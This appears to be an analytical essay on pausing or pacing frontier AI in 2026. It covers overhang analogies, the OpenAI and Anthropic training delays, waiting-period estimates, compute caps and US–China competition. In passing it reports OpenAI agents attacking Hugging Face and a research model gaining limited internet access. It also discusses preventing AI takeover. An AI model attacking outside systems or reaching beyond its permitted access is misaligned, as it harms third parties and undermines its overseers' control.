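The closest match to a hardware overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car had broken the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend.

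Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause came from the technology itself. One generation of cable needed three design changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. When the United States lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, which doesn't suggest that industrial progress in the meantime had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines the next year. The rules are still tighter than before the halt.

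AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps in progress after a pause are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire. Investors and students move to other fields. Makers of the technology's inputs may also slow down when a major customer stops buying. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely progress at its old rate or more slowly.

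Several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they sound, because few of these technologies can have faced an outside ban that was later lifted completely. A reader commenting at AI Impacts also points out that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. The land speed record supports this objection. The essential input was engines, aircraft makers kept paying for better ones, and the record then jumped.

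AI in 2026 would be in a similar position if only training stopped. Companies would still buy chips to serve their customers, and with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, they would not lose all their investors during a short pause. A long halt to both training and new products would be closer to the cases where progress never caught up.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, argues that people who raise the objection often don't make clear what it is meant to prove. They might mean that an overhang makes a pause less useful than it first appears, or that it makes a pause worse than no pause. The catch-up model easily supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim also requires that losing experience with intermediate systems does more harm than the extra time does good.

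Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They argue that building AIs as early as possible does nothing to solve the alignment problem. They also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's conduct is a reason to distrust him, but it doesn't refute the argument. Still, anyone who sincerely feared an overhang would also want to slow chip production.

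### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it warned that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to coordinate later and did not call for a slowdown now.

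OpenAI then slowed down on its own after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

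On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

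Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the run begins. But it accepts that something was delayed, since Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's current products still came out on schedule.

These pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. If computing power triples every year, it grows by only about 14% in six weeks.

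### How six weeks become three days

The delay they bring may be just as small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving the methods and data for that run, and existing models can help them. When the run starts, it will use better methods than it would have in November. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

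A rough calculation, much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how little that might be. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days costs

0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days of research.

If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, the delay would have been much closer to 42 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that about 94% of the lost time is recovered, which is close to the catch-up model.

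Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to research still better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

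A waiting period achieves more than a single six-week delay because it applies again to each new model. It also slows research more as progress speeds up. At the current pace, a model that finished training 60 days ago can handle tasks about two thirds as long as the newest model can. If the time horizon doubled every month, it could handle tasks only a quarter as long. The rule, which Amodei compares to a reactor's control rod, would therefore have the most effect when a gradual transition was about to become sudden.

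But research continues under this rule because companies can keep using their older models. They might also present one large advance as several small ones that each fall below the threshold. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait covers every improvement.

### A later transition or a longer one?

A pause before a takeoff mainly delays it. At the current pace, AI would go from 27-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks in about 22 months. In the resume model, it would still take about 22 months after a one-year pause. Institutions would have another year to prepare but no more time to respond once the change was under way. Halving the pace throughout would stretch the 22 months to 45. At that slower pace, the time horizon would have grown 1.5-fold instead of 2.2-fold during the 128 days California took to sue.

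Leicht (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position, but thinks pacing could let people adjust the speed to what their institutions can handle.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project suggests several ways to do this:

- The government could temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
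- It could set minimum shares, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company has to publish.
- It could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. At the current pace, those models handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest ones can.
- It could limit the risk that each company creates, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year that still adds up to about 11%, and nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk reliably.

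Larsen and Dean (2026) develop the idea of minimum shares in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Under their full proposal, companies would log what every chip is doing, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap, so a company couldn't avoid it by relabelling ordinary research as safety work.

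But this cap would also create an overhang. The company would keep its chips and use them to serve customers, so if the cap suddenly ended, it could raise the share of its computing power devoted to capabilities from 15% to 64%, more than a fourfold increase. Larsen and Dean say the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and should go towards building a more durable system. Because of the possible jump, that system would have to be ready before the cap ended.

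The effect of a waiting period also depends on what it delays. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer may keep training a model while outsiders wait for the results of its safety tests, but may not use it for other work during that time. The proposal avoids delaying the next training run because better methods would accumulate in the meantime and cause a jump in capabilities later.

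### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Hanson expects competition to discipline AI systems, because customers can leave a supplier that treats them badly. But customers can also leave a supplier that falls behind. If two developers are level and one loses six weeks of progress, its rival's models can soon do tasks about 30% longer than its own models can. Only the company that slows down loses customers, investors and staff, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from a safer transition.

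Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the July signatories made the same point, citing "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Competition can also weaken rules a company has already adopted. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

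The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept a small loss. Because research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay, the delay was easier for the company to accept but achieved little.

Competition can sometimes spread good practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then became more interested in the same practices. This works for measures that attract recruits, but a company that fell far behind would probably stop appealing to many of them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself.

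A law that slowed every US company equally would remove most of the penalty for slowing down first. The US government has already shown that it can act quickly on finished models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

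### What would Chinese developers do?

If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a slowdown in the United States might only change who led the transition. A December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, argues that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because much of their progress depends on American models.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have proved and buy specialised training data after it gets cheaper. Their public models trail American ones by about seven months. The leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to recover about half of that lead by learning from American models, though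 the evidence for this estimate is scarce.

A US cap on research computing would shorten the US lead by less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three. If US companies cut their research computing to a quarter, they would lose two doublings and keep a lead of 6.5 months. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that, the lead would fall to just over three months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall US advantage in computing power at only nine to one but also thinks the United States has room to slow down.

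ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies train at full speed but makes them wait another six months before releasing each new model. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the US lead might not shrink at all. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, this wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities.

Chinese developers may also need American models less in the future. They are closest to the frontier in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, but anyone using a coding agent can still see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes. If Chinese developers used this output to build agents that could do AI research without further help from American models, a US slowdown would affect them much less.

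ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. Lifland disagrees because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible US lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The first Chinese reaction to Amodei's September proposal was discouraging. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.
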